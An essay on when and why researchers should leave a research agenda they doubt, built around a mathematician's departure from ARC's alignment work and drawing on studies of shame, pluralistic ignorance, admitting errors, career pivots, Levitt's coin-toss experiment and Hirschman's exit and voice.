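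A researcher has only one career and can't wait a century to find out whether she was right. Matolcsi could have applied Lakatos's criterion in the spring of 2024, decided that ARC's agenda was degenerating, and still told himself to stay a little longer in case it recovered. To leave, he would also have needed a stopping rule, such as a date set in advance after which he would no longer accept that argument.

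## Shame and the difficulty of explaining one's work

In June 2024, eight months after Matolcsi joined ARC, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. They could see this without knowing anything about neural networks. In *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he explains that he was ashamed to discuss his work because he feared his friends "would see how crazy it was". He now thinks he should have paid attention to his avoidance himself.

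He usually tried to avoid explaining ARC's research to outsiders. When he did try to explain it, within minutes he tended to reach a question he could not answer. He later wrote out three such conversations.

### The questions he could not answer

One conversation was about low probability estimation, ARC's plan to calculate how often a model would do something too rare to show up in tests. The friend asked whether this meant estimating the probability that ChatGPT says a specific word after a hundred words of chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Wasn't that clearly impossible? The question was fair, because a model that picks each word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different hundred-word chains, and the exact probability depends on all of them. Matolcsi replied that ARC only wanted to estimate such probabilities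 as well as the model knows them, but he couldn't explain what that meant when the friend asked.

His reply was reasonable but incomplete. Nobody can work through 10⁴⁷⁰ chains, so ARC needed an easier standard than the exact answer. But a network is a long list of numbers, and it is not obvious how to tell from them what the network knows. For example, it is unclear whether a model that can multiply any two numbers knows the products it has never been asked for. Until someone settles questions like this, nobody can check whether an estimate is as good as what the model knows.

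In the conversation about anomaly detection, Matolcsi's friend could understand and argue against the idea of removing some of the AI's actions, but could no longer follow when Matolcsi moved on to heuristic arguments.

In the rest of the conversation, the friend asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and what the "type signature" of a heuristic argument is. In programming, a type signature describes what a function takes in and what it returns. A program that checks formal proofs, for example, takes a statement and a list of steps and returns "valid" or "invalid". The friend wanted an equally plain description of a heuristic argument, and Matolcsi did not have one.

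ARC was still trying to create a formal language for such arguments, so the failure was not only his, and he could truthfully have said so. But the other two conversations had also ended with ideas that depended on heuristic arguments, which meant the whole plan rested on something he could not describe.

A commenter told Matolcsi that he had at most misunderstood the finer details. The commenter seems to have worked at ARC, since Matolcsi's answer addresses "you guys". The commenter said that the published objections were already several layers deep in the argument, and that the two of them had gone deeper still in January 2025, but took no position on whether the objections were fatal. Matolcsi answered that Christiano's and Xu's replies to these three questions had to count as basics, because without them the agenda would collapse after five minutes of an outsider's questioning. He expected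 that Xu might post an answer in the comments that sounded fairly convincing but that he still wouldn't understand, as had already happened under one of his earlier posts.

Matolcsi judged how basic a question is by how soon it comes up, while the commenter judged it by how much one has to know to settle it. A question that comes up early can still take a long time to answer, so the commenter may be right that nobody can reject ARC's agenda without going into the details. But a researcher who has worked on a plan for a year and can't answer the first question people ask about it has a problem, whatever the details eventually show.

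### Shame, guilt and embarrassment

Matolcsi says he felt guilty that his work was not useful, and ashamed to talk about it. He compares writing his critical posts to describing a year spent either trying to build a perpetual motion machine or trying to build a normal car without realising that petrol exists. He calls this "embarrassing either way".

Psychologists distinguish between shame, guilt and embarrassment. June Tangney, following the psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis, holds that guilt is about something a person has done, while shame is about the kind of person she is. Guilt tends to make people want to confess or put things right, and shame tends to make them want to hide. Embarrassment is usually milder and passes sooner, and people can often laugh about it later. For *Are Shame, Guilt, and Embarrassment Distinct Emotions?* (1996), Tangney and colleagues asked students to describe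 times they had felt each emotion. Embarrassment was the most distinct of the three in the students' descriptions. Shame was no more likely than guilt to occur in public, and students quite often felt each of these two emotions when they were alone.

On this view, a researcher who has wasted a month might think, "I spent this month on something useless", and look for something better to do. Another researcher might respond to the same month by thinking, "I am the kind of fool who works on useless things", and hope that nobody asks about the work.

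Other psychologists think shame is mainly about what other people will think of us. In *Shame Closely Tracks the Threat of Devaluation by Others* (2016), Daniel Sznycer and colleagues asked some people in the United States, India and Israel how ashamed they would be of various acts and failings, and asked others how badly they would think of someone for the same things. The two sets of ratings matched closely. In a later study, *The True Trigger of Shame* (2018), Theresa Robertson and colleagues had people play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. The experimenters then told players, at random, either that the rest of the group wanted to keep playing with them or that it wanted to exclude them. Exclusion made people feel more ashamed, and even those who had contributed the most tended to feel it.

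If this second view is right, shame is weaker evidence that something is wrong with an agenda. It reflects what a researcher expects other people to think of her, and she may be wrong about their opinion or they may be mistaken. Matolcsi's explanation, that he feared what his friends would see, fits this view well. But his friends' objections were largely ones he already had himself, so his own judgement matched the one he feared from them.

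### Why shame delays correction

Matolcsi could have taken his shame in June 2024 as a sign that something was wrong, but it also made him avoid the conversations in which he might have worked out what it was. Because he changed the subject, his friends could not ask a second question or say what they thought of his first answer. He also lost the chance to find out that they would have been kinder than he feared.

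*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when two psychologists left their work open to questions. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published a paper reporting that women preferred more attractive make-up when their testosterone was high, and had made their data and analysis public. A colleague who planned to use these in a statistics workshop contacted them, worried that the main analysis did not allow for testosterone affecting some women's preferences more than others', an omission that typically makes false positives more likely. Within a couple of days Jones and DeBruine agreed, found that their main result was no longer statistically significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

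They had made it easy for someone to offer criticism, even though they had not sought it. A researcher who avoids talking about her work loses this kind of accidental help.

Matolcsi probably missed few new objections by avoiding talking to friends about his work. He knew the main ones and constantly raised them with Christiano and Xu. But his friends could have helped him decide whether to stay. Christiano and Xu were in a poor position to advise him on that, since they were running the project he doubted. A friend who had heard him fail to explain the project might have asked why he was still working on it, which was the question he later dreaded from his readers.

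### When shame is a poor guide

Some sound research seems absurd to outsiders. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If a cryptographer described this at dinner, the other guests would probably say it was impossible.

She could answer with two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Her friend is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

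A cryptographer who is asked "Isn't this clearly impossible?" might well feel embarrassed at first, but she has no reason to change the subject if she can answer. The question is weak evidence against a research idea. It matters much more whether the researcher has an answer that the other person can follow or check.

ARC's answers are clearer now. It conjectures that its estimates can always match random sampling. The friend who asked what "as well as the model knows" meant might still doubt this, but would at least know what ARC was claiming. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains the underlying idea with a simulated game of billiards, in which someone expects the balls to spread evenly over the table and finds that they end up more often on one side. People have eventually explained almost every surprise of this kind, but nobody can yet predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a random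 set of maths problems without running it. If Matolcsi had been able to say this in 2024, his friends' visit might have gone differently. He was ashamed partly because the plan was so unclear at the time, but an unclear plan can still turn out to be sound.

Low confidence does not have to cause shame. Christiano thinks ARC will probably fail at its most ambitious goals, and he says so in the post in which he asks people to join it. A commenter told him it made no sense to claim both that today's AI systems are not aligned and that existing methods have a 70–80% chance of not breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano replied that a method "breaks down", in his sense, when nobody can use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over, and that existing systems won't take over. The commenter said this cleared up most of the confusion, but then questioned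 whether the field had any alignment techniques worth the name. Christiano did not win the argument, but he could explain what he meant when asked, which Matolcsi had been unable to do.

A researcher can also feel no shame about work that is wrong. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. The rays did not exist, but many other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing their effects. Blondlot was happy to demonstrate them to visitors, including the American physicist Robert Wood in 1904. The demonstration depended on an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays out. Wood quietly removed it in the dark, and the measurements continued as if it were still there.

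Practice can remove shame too. In *leogao's shortform* on LessWrong, leogao describes arguing with a man who said he had had thousands of similar conversations and had a response to basically every argument. Leogao decided that this was probably true but did not mean the man was right. Leogao had also once defended a claim with so many prepared replies that nobody could easily find a hole in it, although nobody was convinced either. A researcher who has explained a doubtful agenda a hundred times will probably feel more comfortable than one who has explained it twice, even if the agenda is no better.

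Shame is a better reason to examine a research agenda than to leave it. A researcher who notices that she avoids explaining her work can ask herself what she is afraid someone will say, and whether she already believes it.

### Why private doubts stay private

When several people hide their doubts, each may think she is the only one who has doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland demonstrated it in *Pluralistic Ignorance* (1987) by giving students a deliberately confusing text and inviting them to ask for help if they had serious trouble understanding it. The students tended to keep quiet for fear of embarrassment, but assumed others were quiet because they understood. The same can easily happen at a research meeting where someone presents a difficult plan and asks for questions.

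Silence is often weak evidence of agreement. Suppose five members of a ten-person team doubt its agenda, but only one says so. Four of the nine silent members are doubters, so a newcomer who picks one of the nine at random has a 44% chance of picking a doubter, only slightly below the 50% chance for the whole team.

People may also say things they don't believe. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, and he argues that people misrepresent what they know in the same way. In his account, each person will speak honestly once a certain number of others have.

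In a hypothetical team of six researchers, everyone privately doubts the agenda. Two of them will say so once one colleague has. The other four are waiting for two, three, four and five colleagues respectively. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks, and the team looks united. Then one of the first two gets a job offer elsewhere and no longer minds going first. Once she has spoken, the other joins her, which prompts the researcher who was waiting for two, and so on until all six have spoken. An outsider would think the whole team had lost faith in a week, although everyone's opinion was the same as before the job offer. Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

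If the second researcher had been waiting for three colleagues to speak instead of one, only the first would have spoken. To an outsider, the team would have looked the same as one in which only one person had doubts.

Little suggests that people at ARC hid their doubts from one another. Matolcsi told Christiano and Xu what he thought, and he understood that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans only a 10–20% chance of success. People who openly say a plan will probably fail feel little pressure to pretend otherwise. Matolcsi was much less open with people outside ARC, and he later admitted that even his first critical post understated how early his doubts had begun.

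Pluralistic ignorance may be more common in the wider field. Wentworth's Carol believes her work is useful because the people around her act as if it is, and she would be a clear case if some of them privately doubted it. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that few of them thought current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives, and that respondents misjudged some of one another's attitudes. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked specialists to rate many research areas by importance and by how much progress they thought possible.

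Neither survey can show how many researchers doubt their own agenda, because someone can think that the field as a whole is failing and that her own project is the exception. A more useful survey would ask researchers for their private estimate of their own agenda's chances, and then what they think their colleagues would say.

### What admitting a mistake costs

People stay silent partly because they expect honesty to damage their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) tested this expectation in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, using 281 published scientists recruited mostly through psychologists' mailing lists and social media. About half imagined that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding of their own that they were proud of. The rest imagined this happening to someone else's well-known finding.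 In some versions, the original scientist then admitted online to having probably been wrong, and in others the scientist still insisted that the effect was real.

The participants answered 15 questions about the damage, such as whether people would suspect questionable research practices or avoid collaborating with the scientist. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more damage, those who imagined themselves in the story expected 2.87 on average, while those judging somebody else gave 2.24. The second group judged the scientist less harshly for admitting the mistake (2.09) than for denying it (2.38).

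So scientists seem to expect more blame than they would give. But one group of participants predicted how other scientists would react, while the other described how they would react themselves. Some of the gap could arise because people describe themselves as fairer than they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) describes a study in which Americans rated an imaginary researcher before and after a failed replication, and says that such research suggests scientists' fears may be well-founded.

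On one measure, scientists seem to have misjudged the direction of an admission's effect as well as its size. They expected that admitting the error would make people slightly more suspicious of their other work (3.04 with an admission, 2.86 without), but those judging someone else were slightly less suspicious after an admission (2.05 against 2.27). Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the contrast between them was.

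The study is also only a partial guide for someone with private doubts about an agenda. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's story, everyone already knows about the failed replication, and the scientist only chooses how to respond. A researcher whose doubts nobody suspects can choose to say nothing. Even if people respect her for speaking up, they might have thought just as well of her if she had stayed silent.

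The scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence Project were closer to this position, because they volunteered. Rohrer and her co-organisers invited psychologists to write publicly about one of their own findings that they no longer trusted, provided that the main reason was their own mistake. The invitation drew about 4,700 page views and much praise. By July 2018 the project had received statements about six studies, and another seven came in after it published a draft of its results. By April 2019 one of the papers discussed in the statements had 740 citations, although two had only nine.

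Christopher Chabris has said that in a 1992 experiment on how 16 chess masters recognised positions, he and his co-author tried several rules for discarding unusual results and used an uncommon one that happened to support their hypothesis. He still thinks the hypothesis may be true, "but not because of our experiment". His statement is a useful model for someone who doubts an agenda, because he withdrew his evidence for the claim without having to prove the claim false.

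Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of scientists in several disciplines, and concluded that losing confidence in one's own findings is surprisingly common but rarely made public. They recruited through Facebook groups, mailing lists and Twitter, so scientists who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to respond. The project can't show how much such an admission usually harms a researcher, because the people who came forward may have been those with the least to lose, and they received a publication in return. Most wrote about a single paper, often an old one, whereas a researcher who says her employer's agenda won't work is criticising work that her colleagues are still doing and that pays her salary.

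Seniority also makes it easier to voice doubts about one's field. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht became president of a society for the study of motivation. In the comments on one of his essays, he recommended a paper that he said exposes "the vacuousness of the concept", and joked that his first real act as president might be to organise a symposium on what motivation even is. A new member of a six-person team would risk more by saying the same about the team's central idea.

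Matolcsi took little of this risk in public, because he published his criticisms only after he had left ARC.

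## The fear of having nowhere else to go

Matolcsi changed the subject out of shame when friends asked about his work, but he says he kept doing the work largely out of cowardice, by which he means he was afraid that if he left ARC, he would find nothing else to do.

*If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options* gives a first-person account of the reasoning behind this fear. The writer wanted to stay in AI safety, thought of mathematics as his main skill, and saw nowhere better than ARC to use it. Programming might have given him more options, but he was very bad at it, and every attempt to improve had gone badly.

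All of this may have been true, but it left him with nowhere to go only if all jobs in AI safety required mathematics or code, and he had not checked whether they did.

### What happened when Matolcsi looked

He spent months of afternoons reading, and as he got to know the field better, he began to think about what he could do with his other skills. He later received offers from the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute.

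He also thought of several things he could do without either employer. He could become a journalist or an influential blogger, or a general investigator in the style of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes long essays on the risks of AI. He even considered working on acausal trade, the study of how agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate. All of these looked better to him than staying at ARC. Many would never have been advertised as jobs, so he could not have found them by checking who was hiring mathematicians.

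He also assumed, until after he had left, that research jobs were the interesting ones. He took the post at the AI Office partly as a personal sacrifice, because he thought the work was important. About a year and a half after his job search, he wrote that he had been very wrong. He enjoys enforcing regulation more than any of his earlier roles, which include pure mathematics, an internship in finance and his research at ARC. He compares the work to a complicated board game in which a player who uses a few cards well can win more of them. He now thinks it was "pretty dumb" to call research the most interesting kind of work when he had hardly tried any other.

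His account may be biased, since people often come to like a choice they have already made, and his post ends by inviting EU citizens to apply to the AI Office. But he had expected to dislike the job, so he was not just finding what he had hoped for. A commenter who enjoys technical research described a similar experience with management and with learning about national security, though they admitted to liking non-technical subjects more than many of their colleagues do.

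Matolcsi now calls his fear unfounded. Even if he needed those months of reading to get hired, he did not need to spend them hoping to settle the argument about ARC's agenda. He also could have started reading as soon as he began to doubt the agenda.

He is also only one person, and he was well placed. He had a strong mathematical background and more than a year's experience alongside some of the best-known theorists in the field, and he was paid while he prepared. In his view, knowing the field and the people in it is valuable in itself, but someone on the edge of the field has much less of that knowledge.

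### People for whom it went differently

In the discussion of Matolcsi's later post, one commenter said they advise talented young graduates in Europe to give up their studies and move to the United States, where they expect all the key decisions about AI to be made. Another commenter asked where a 21-year-old niece in Spain would live if she did this, and on what grounds she would get a visa, given that she was studying on a scholarship and had no income or support from her parents. If she were afraid to leave, her fear would be reasonable.

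*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an account by an independent researcher in Kagoshima, Japan, who spent four years trying to make a career in the field before giving up. Christiano paid for nine months of his work in 2019 and early 2020. When that money ran out, two funds rejected his applications for more. He needed about $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and any gaps between grants. He knew of no organisation that would employ him remotely, and for family reasons he did not want to move to a city where alignment researchers worked. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to live on while he took part.

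His reason for leaving was not that he had stopped believing in an agenda, and he urged his readers to stay in the field. His case is relevant because he looked hard for another way to continue and found none. He lacked the advantages that Matolcsi had: he had a bachelor's degree in computer science, knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field, and lived far from the people who might have vouched for him.

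Yet he had other options. He planned to return to software, which he enjoyed partly because he could tell whether a program worked, whereas in research he always doubted that he was being useful. He had been right that he could not continue as a paid researcher from Kagoshima, but later that year he began other work in the field, coordinating applications for another edition of the same camp.

Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, describes a much smaller move. He had spent six months on mechanistic interpretability and had especially high hopes for a method of tracing how features inside a language model combine to produce its behaviour. His results were disappointing. When he looked for the mechanism that makes a small model refuse certain requests, he found almost nothing of interest. He decided to study what models do by experimenting on them, without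 first committing to a theory of their internal parts.

Tan was leaving just as other people were becoming more optimistic about the field, and he felt "very conflicted". He also could not be sure that his poor results were due to the field. He lists a lack of good mentors, poor self-management and mediocre research taste among the causes, and thinks the biggest was that he did not enjoy the work. But he had little reason to fear unemployment. He already had a place for January on MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, where his mentor would be Owain Evans, whose experiments he admired. He would still be studying language models, and he did not rule out returning to the field.

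It is hard to say how common any of these outcomes is, because people who write about leaving a field are a small and unusual group. Those who looked for another job, found nothing and stayed have little reason to publish an essay about it. Still, the three accounts show that a lot depends on what a person can bring to the next job and how long she can afford to look for it.

### What it costs to change direction

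A researcher who finds another job may still do worse work in it, at least for a while. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and had grown stronger over five decades.

To measure the distance, they compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's earlier papers cite. They counted the citations to each journal, treated each set of counts as a vector, and subtracted the cosine of the angle between the two vectors from 1. The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. A researcher who used to cite only one journal and now cites it equally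 with a second would score 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

This does not show that a particular researcher's work would suffer by the same amount if she moved. She might be moving because her old topic has run out of good problems, in which case her next papers on it would have been weak too. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports a similar pattern in the first 12 years or so of a career, when the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less often than scientists in general. It suggests that this may be partly because people switch when they find an area dull or too hard to make progress in. Later in their careers, the most productive scientists switched more often than average.

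Hill and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that drew researchers into a new subject even if their old work was going well. They found a substantial penalty there too, so failing topics probably do not explain the whole effect. However, researchers still chose whether to respond to the pandemic, and many must have written their papers in a hurry.

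*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports a related advantage in staying specialised. When a researcher's specialisation was one standard deviation higher, her papers received about 25% more citations each. The study compares researchers with themselves at different times, so lasting differences in ability cannot explain the result. The advantage was smaller for more experienced researchers and for those who published a lot, but specialising did no harm at any career stage in the data.

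The comparison cannot rule out other changes during a career, such as a researcher specialising because a line of work has started to go well. It is also better evidence against working on many subjects at once than against changing subjects, because a researcher can leave one subject and then specialise in the next. The researcher in Kagoshima came to a similar view of his own four years. He first thought his main mistake was starting to produce results before learning the basics of machine learning. Nine months after leaving, he thought the projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, where each could build on the last. Because he had jumped between areas, he had started from scratch each time.

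For a researcher who doubts her agenda, the size of the penalty for changing fields matters less than whether she would still do more good in the new field than in her present one. Suppose she would do 4 units of good a month in a new field if she had always worked there, but only half as much, 2 units, as a newcomer. If her present work does 3 units a month, the penalty is a good reason to stay, because without it she should have moved. If her present work does only 0.2, she should move even if the penalty were 90%, since she would still do 0.4 units in the new field.

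The penalty also concerns research, and some of it comes from things that may not matter elsewhere, such as not knowing which papers to cite. These studies are therefore no basis for predicting how a mathematician will do as a regulator. They are more relevant to Tan's move, which was close enough to his earlier work that much of what he knew remained useful.

### Levitt's coin tosses

People who are afraid to leave a job might be happier if somebody made them go. Researchers can rarely test this, because they cannot order people to resign. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) instead asked people who could not make up their minds to let a coin toss decide. He recruited many of them through the blog and podcast of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book he co-wrote.

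In January 2013 Levitt opened a website where visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, end a relationship or dye their hair, and answered a short survey before the site tossed a virtual coin. He encouraged those whose toss came up for change to make it within two months, and asked the rest to leave things as they were for at least two months. He surveyed them after two months and again after six. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses. "Should I quit my job?" was the most popular of the important questions, with 2,186.

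Many people followed the coin toss, particularly when little was at stake. After two months, those whose toss came up for making a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than those whose toss came up against it. For important decisions, the difference was 11 points. For quitting a job, it was only 6 points after two months and 7 after six months.

Six months later, those who quit were happier than those who stayed by about 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. But they may have had better prospects to begin with, so Levitt used the coin to estimate the effect of quitting itself. He compared people whose toss came up "quit" with those whose toss came up "stay", and divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share who quit. The division is necessary because most people would have made the same choice however the coin landed. If the toss affects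 happiness only by getting some people to quit, the whole difference in happiness must come from those few.

This method suggests that making a change raised happiness by about 2.2 points after six months, for all the important decisions together. For quitting a job the figure is 5.2 points, enough to take someone from miserable to delighted. After two months, Levitt found no clear effect in either case. Economists would normally expect people who are truly undecided to end up about equally well off whichever option they choose, so he concluded that people may be too cautious about big changes.

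The 5.2-point figure for quitting is much less reliable than it seems. Multiplying it by the 7-percentage-point difference in quitting shows that the coin made the average person only about 0.36 points happier. Levitt attributes all of that gain to the roughly one person in fourteen whose decision the coin changed, so a small error in either the average gain or the difference in quitting would change the result a lot. By the usual calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9.7 points, though nobody can gain more than 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. That calculation may itself be misleading, because the coin had only a weak influence on quitting.

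Someone cited the study in the comments on *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, and another reader objected that nearly the whole result comes from two questions, about quitting a job and breaking up. That is a fair description of the six-month results, because no other important question produced a statistically significant effect on happiness. People who broke up because of the coin were also significantly more likely to say after two months that they had decided correctly, and after six months that they were better off than before. Levitt found no significant effect on either measure for people who quit their jobs.

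His participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin settle an important decision. About two-fifths of those who had not named a friend for Levitt to contact never completed a follow-up survey. People who had followed the coin seem to have been more likely to respond, which Levitt estimates could account for up to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions after six months. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to respond if the coin had told them to make a change, which would have been a more serious problem. Participants' friends also described those who had made a change as happier, but too few friends responded to test whether the coin had caused the difference.

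In the paper, Levitt calls his results "merely suggestive". He was bolder in the press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), where he said "we would all be better off if we did more quitting" and advised people who cannot decide to choose the option that involves a change.

This is reasonable advice for breaking a tie, and the study gives it modest support. But Levitt measured how happy people were, not how much good they did. Matolcsi, who liked ARC apart from the guilt, could have become less happy by leaving and still been right to go. The results also don't separate people who had another job waiting from those who resigned with nothing arranged, which is the difference a frightened researcher cares about most.

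### What a doubter can know before she looks

A researcher usually knows how many months she could live on her savings, whether her visa depends on her employer, and whether her family could move. The researcher in Kagoshima was well placed to judge these constraints, and they did limit what he could do.

A researcher is likely to know much more about her own field than about who outside it would want to employ her, which of her skills they would value, or whether she would enjoy the work. Matolcsi was wrong about all three. His years in mathematics had taught him where mathematicians work, but very little about jobs he had never considered. If a researcher cannot think of anywhere else to go, it may only be because she has not looked.

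Even a well-founded fear of finding nothing is rarely a good reason not to look. Suppose Elena does 1 unit of good a month and has two years of work ahead of her. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that she could find a job in which she would do 3. Looking would take a month's worth of her working time, spread over four months, so she would do 1 unit less good in that period. If she found the job, she would gain 2 extra units a month for the remaining 20 months, or 40 units. A 10% chance of that is worth 4 units, four times what she would lose by looking. She should look unless she thinks her chance of success is below 2.5%.

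Some people have more to lose by looking for other work. An employer might treat an application elsewhere as disloyal, or a researcher might find rejection so painful that she does little work for weeks. Matolcsi had very little to lose, because his colleagues already knew about his doubts and were kind about them, and by his own account his work was contributing almost nothing.

Applications also give her better evidence than encouragement does. People who tell her that she sounds well qualified may mean it, but they risk nothing by saying so, and they may not know what employers are looking for. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is a plausible candidate for a certain kind of job and that she is not. If she is, each application has a 20% chance of leading to an interview, and if she is not, none of them will. After three applications without an interview, the probability that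 she is a plausible candidate is still about 34%. After ten it is about 10%. (This treats the applications as independent. If the same weak CV spoiled all of them, ten failures would tell her less about her abilities than about her CV.)

Three rejections are therefore a poor reason to give up. After ten, she should probably try another kind of job or learn a skill these employers want, and it may make sense to keep her current job for the salary while she does.

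## How organisations keep or drop an agenda

When a researcher leaves an agenda she doubts, the agenda usually continues. Her former colleagues still have salaries and half-finished projects, and a funder is still paying for the plan. A group can stay with a failing agenda even if each member reasons fairly well, and it can become more committed when its doubters leave.

### What holds a group to its plan

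Many small research groups exist because of one founder's idea, and sometimes only the founder can state it properly. This is hard on newcomers, as Matolcsi found at ARC, and it also makes the agenda harder to end. Anyone else who objects may have described the plan wrongly, so only the founders can say that it has failed. The decision to stop is then left to the founders, who have put the most into the agenda.

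Hiring makes the group more confident than the evidence alone would. People tend to apply to groups whose plans they find plausible, and interviewers tend to like candidates who share their enthusiasm. Departures have the same effect. Suppose ten researchers have seen the same evidence, and two of them give the agenda a 2% chance of success, two give it 5%, two 10%, two 15% and two 20%. Their average estimate is 10.4%. If the four most sceptical leave, the average rises to 15%, although nobody has learned anything new.

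Funding can also keep a group on its plan. Funders often give a grant for a particular piece of research, so a group that admits the research isn't working may lose the money it needs to look for something better. A funder could avoid this by supporting researchers whatever they work on, but the researchers could then afford to continue with a bad plan for longer.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty matters because it can keep people in the organisation long enough to try voice.

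When people leave, managers may learn that something is wrong, but they also lose those who could have explained the problem. Hirschman argued that competition from lorries had made Nigeria's state railway less likely to improve its poor service. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and losing their fares mattered little to the railway's finances because it could rely on public money.

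A research group with a secure grant similarly loses no income if a doubter resigns without giving a reason, and it can replace her with someone who believes in the plan. Her colleagues may conclude that she was tired or wanted to live somewhere else.

People in charge listen more carefully to a critic who might leave, and can come to ignore one who never does, so Hirschman did not conclude that critics should always stay. He discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. Colleagues may also come to discount a researcher who asks the same three questions for a year, even if they answer her kindly.

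A researcher can also leave and then speak up. Matolcsi did this with ARC's support, and one of ARC's researchers conceded a point to him only after he left. A group therefore loses much less when its critics explain why they left and someone still in the group takes the explanation seriously.

Hirschman supports his theory with well-chosen examples, but these can't show how often departures leave a research group worse at judging its own plan. There is better evidence on the related question of whether organisations find it harder to stop a project when it is their only one.

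### Drug companies with only one drug

A new cancer drug goes through three phases of trials on patients. The first is small and mainly tests whether the drug is safe. The second also tests whether it works, and the third can involve thousands of people. After each phase, the company has to decide whether to pay for the next, more expensive one.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They wanted to compare established firms, which had many drugs, with young firms that had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development. Since they had no direct drug sales figures, they counted a firm as young if its yearly revenue was no more than $30 million. They also divided the young firms by whether they had less than $30 million in cash.

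| Type of firm | Drugs that entered phase I | Moved to phase II within two years | Of those, moved to phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Young, all | 96 | 59 (61%) | 8 (14%) |
| Young, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The young firms pushed more of their drugs into phase II, where tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% of the established firms' patients.

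Guedj and Scharfstein think the managers of young firms carry on because they have so much to lose by stopping. Suppose a phase II trial costs $20 million, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell the untested drug for $5 million. If p is the chance of success, the shareholders should want the trial when

200p − 20 ≥ 5,

which means when p is at least 12.5%. But if the manager's job depends on the drug, and keeping the job is worth as much to her as $15 million, she will go ahead when p is only 5%. An executive at an established firm has other drugs to choose from and can drop this one without putting herself out of work. The extra $15 million could also represent over-optimism, which would have the same effect on her decision.

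There is little evidence that young firms had a better reason to carry on because they were betting on more original drugs with larger rewards. Their drugs were about as novel as the established firms', judging by how many earlier drugs worked in the same way. Their drugs also earned less in their first year on the market, with average sales of $12.7 million against $99.7 million for established firms' drugs, though only seven of the young firms' drugs reached the market.

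Other economists had suggested that large firms run trials better because they have had more practice. Guedj and Scharfstein respond mainly by comparing richer and poorer young firms. The young firms with more cash advanced three-quarters of their drugs, while the others advanced half, and inexperience does not obviously explain that difference.

But reluctance to stop can't explain everything in the table. Only 8 of the young firms' 96 original drugs reached phase III (8%), compared with 22 of the established firms' 139 (16%). If the young firms had started with equally good drugs and merely kept more of the bad ones, a smaller share of their phase II drugs would have succeeded, but the same share of their original drugs would have reached phase III. Probably their drugs were worse from the start, or the firms developed them less well, or they couldn't afford phase III, which cost large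 companies $86 million on average. If the drugs were worse and the managers could tell, they should have stopped more of them than the established firms did, but they stopped fewer.

A research group with one agenda resembles a young firm with one drug, but the group may never get a result as clear as a tumour that fails to shrink. The study also gives some reason to doubt that a knowledgeable partner will solve the problem. Nearly two-thirds of the young firms' drugs involved an alliance, typically with a large company that helped pay for the trials. The young firms were about as ready to move these drugs into phase II as the ones they were developing alone.

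### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

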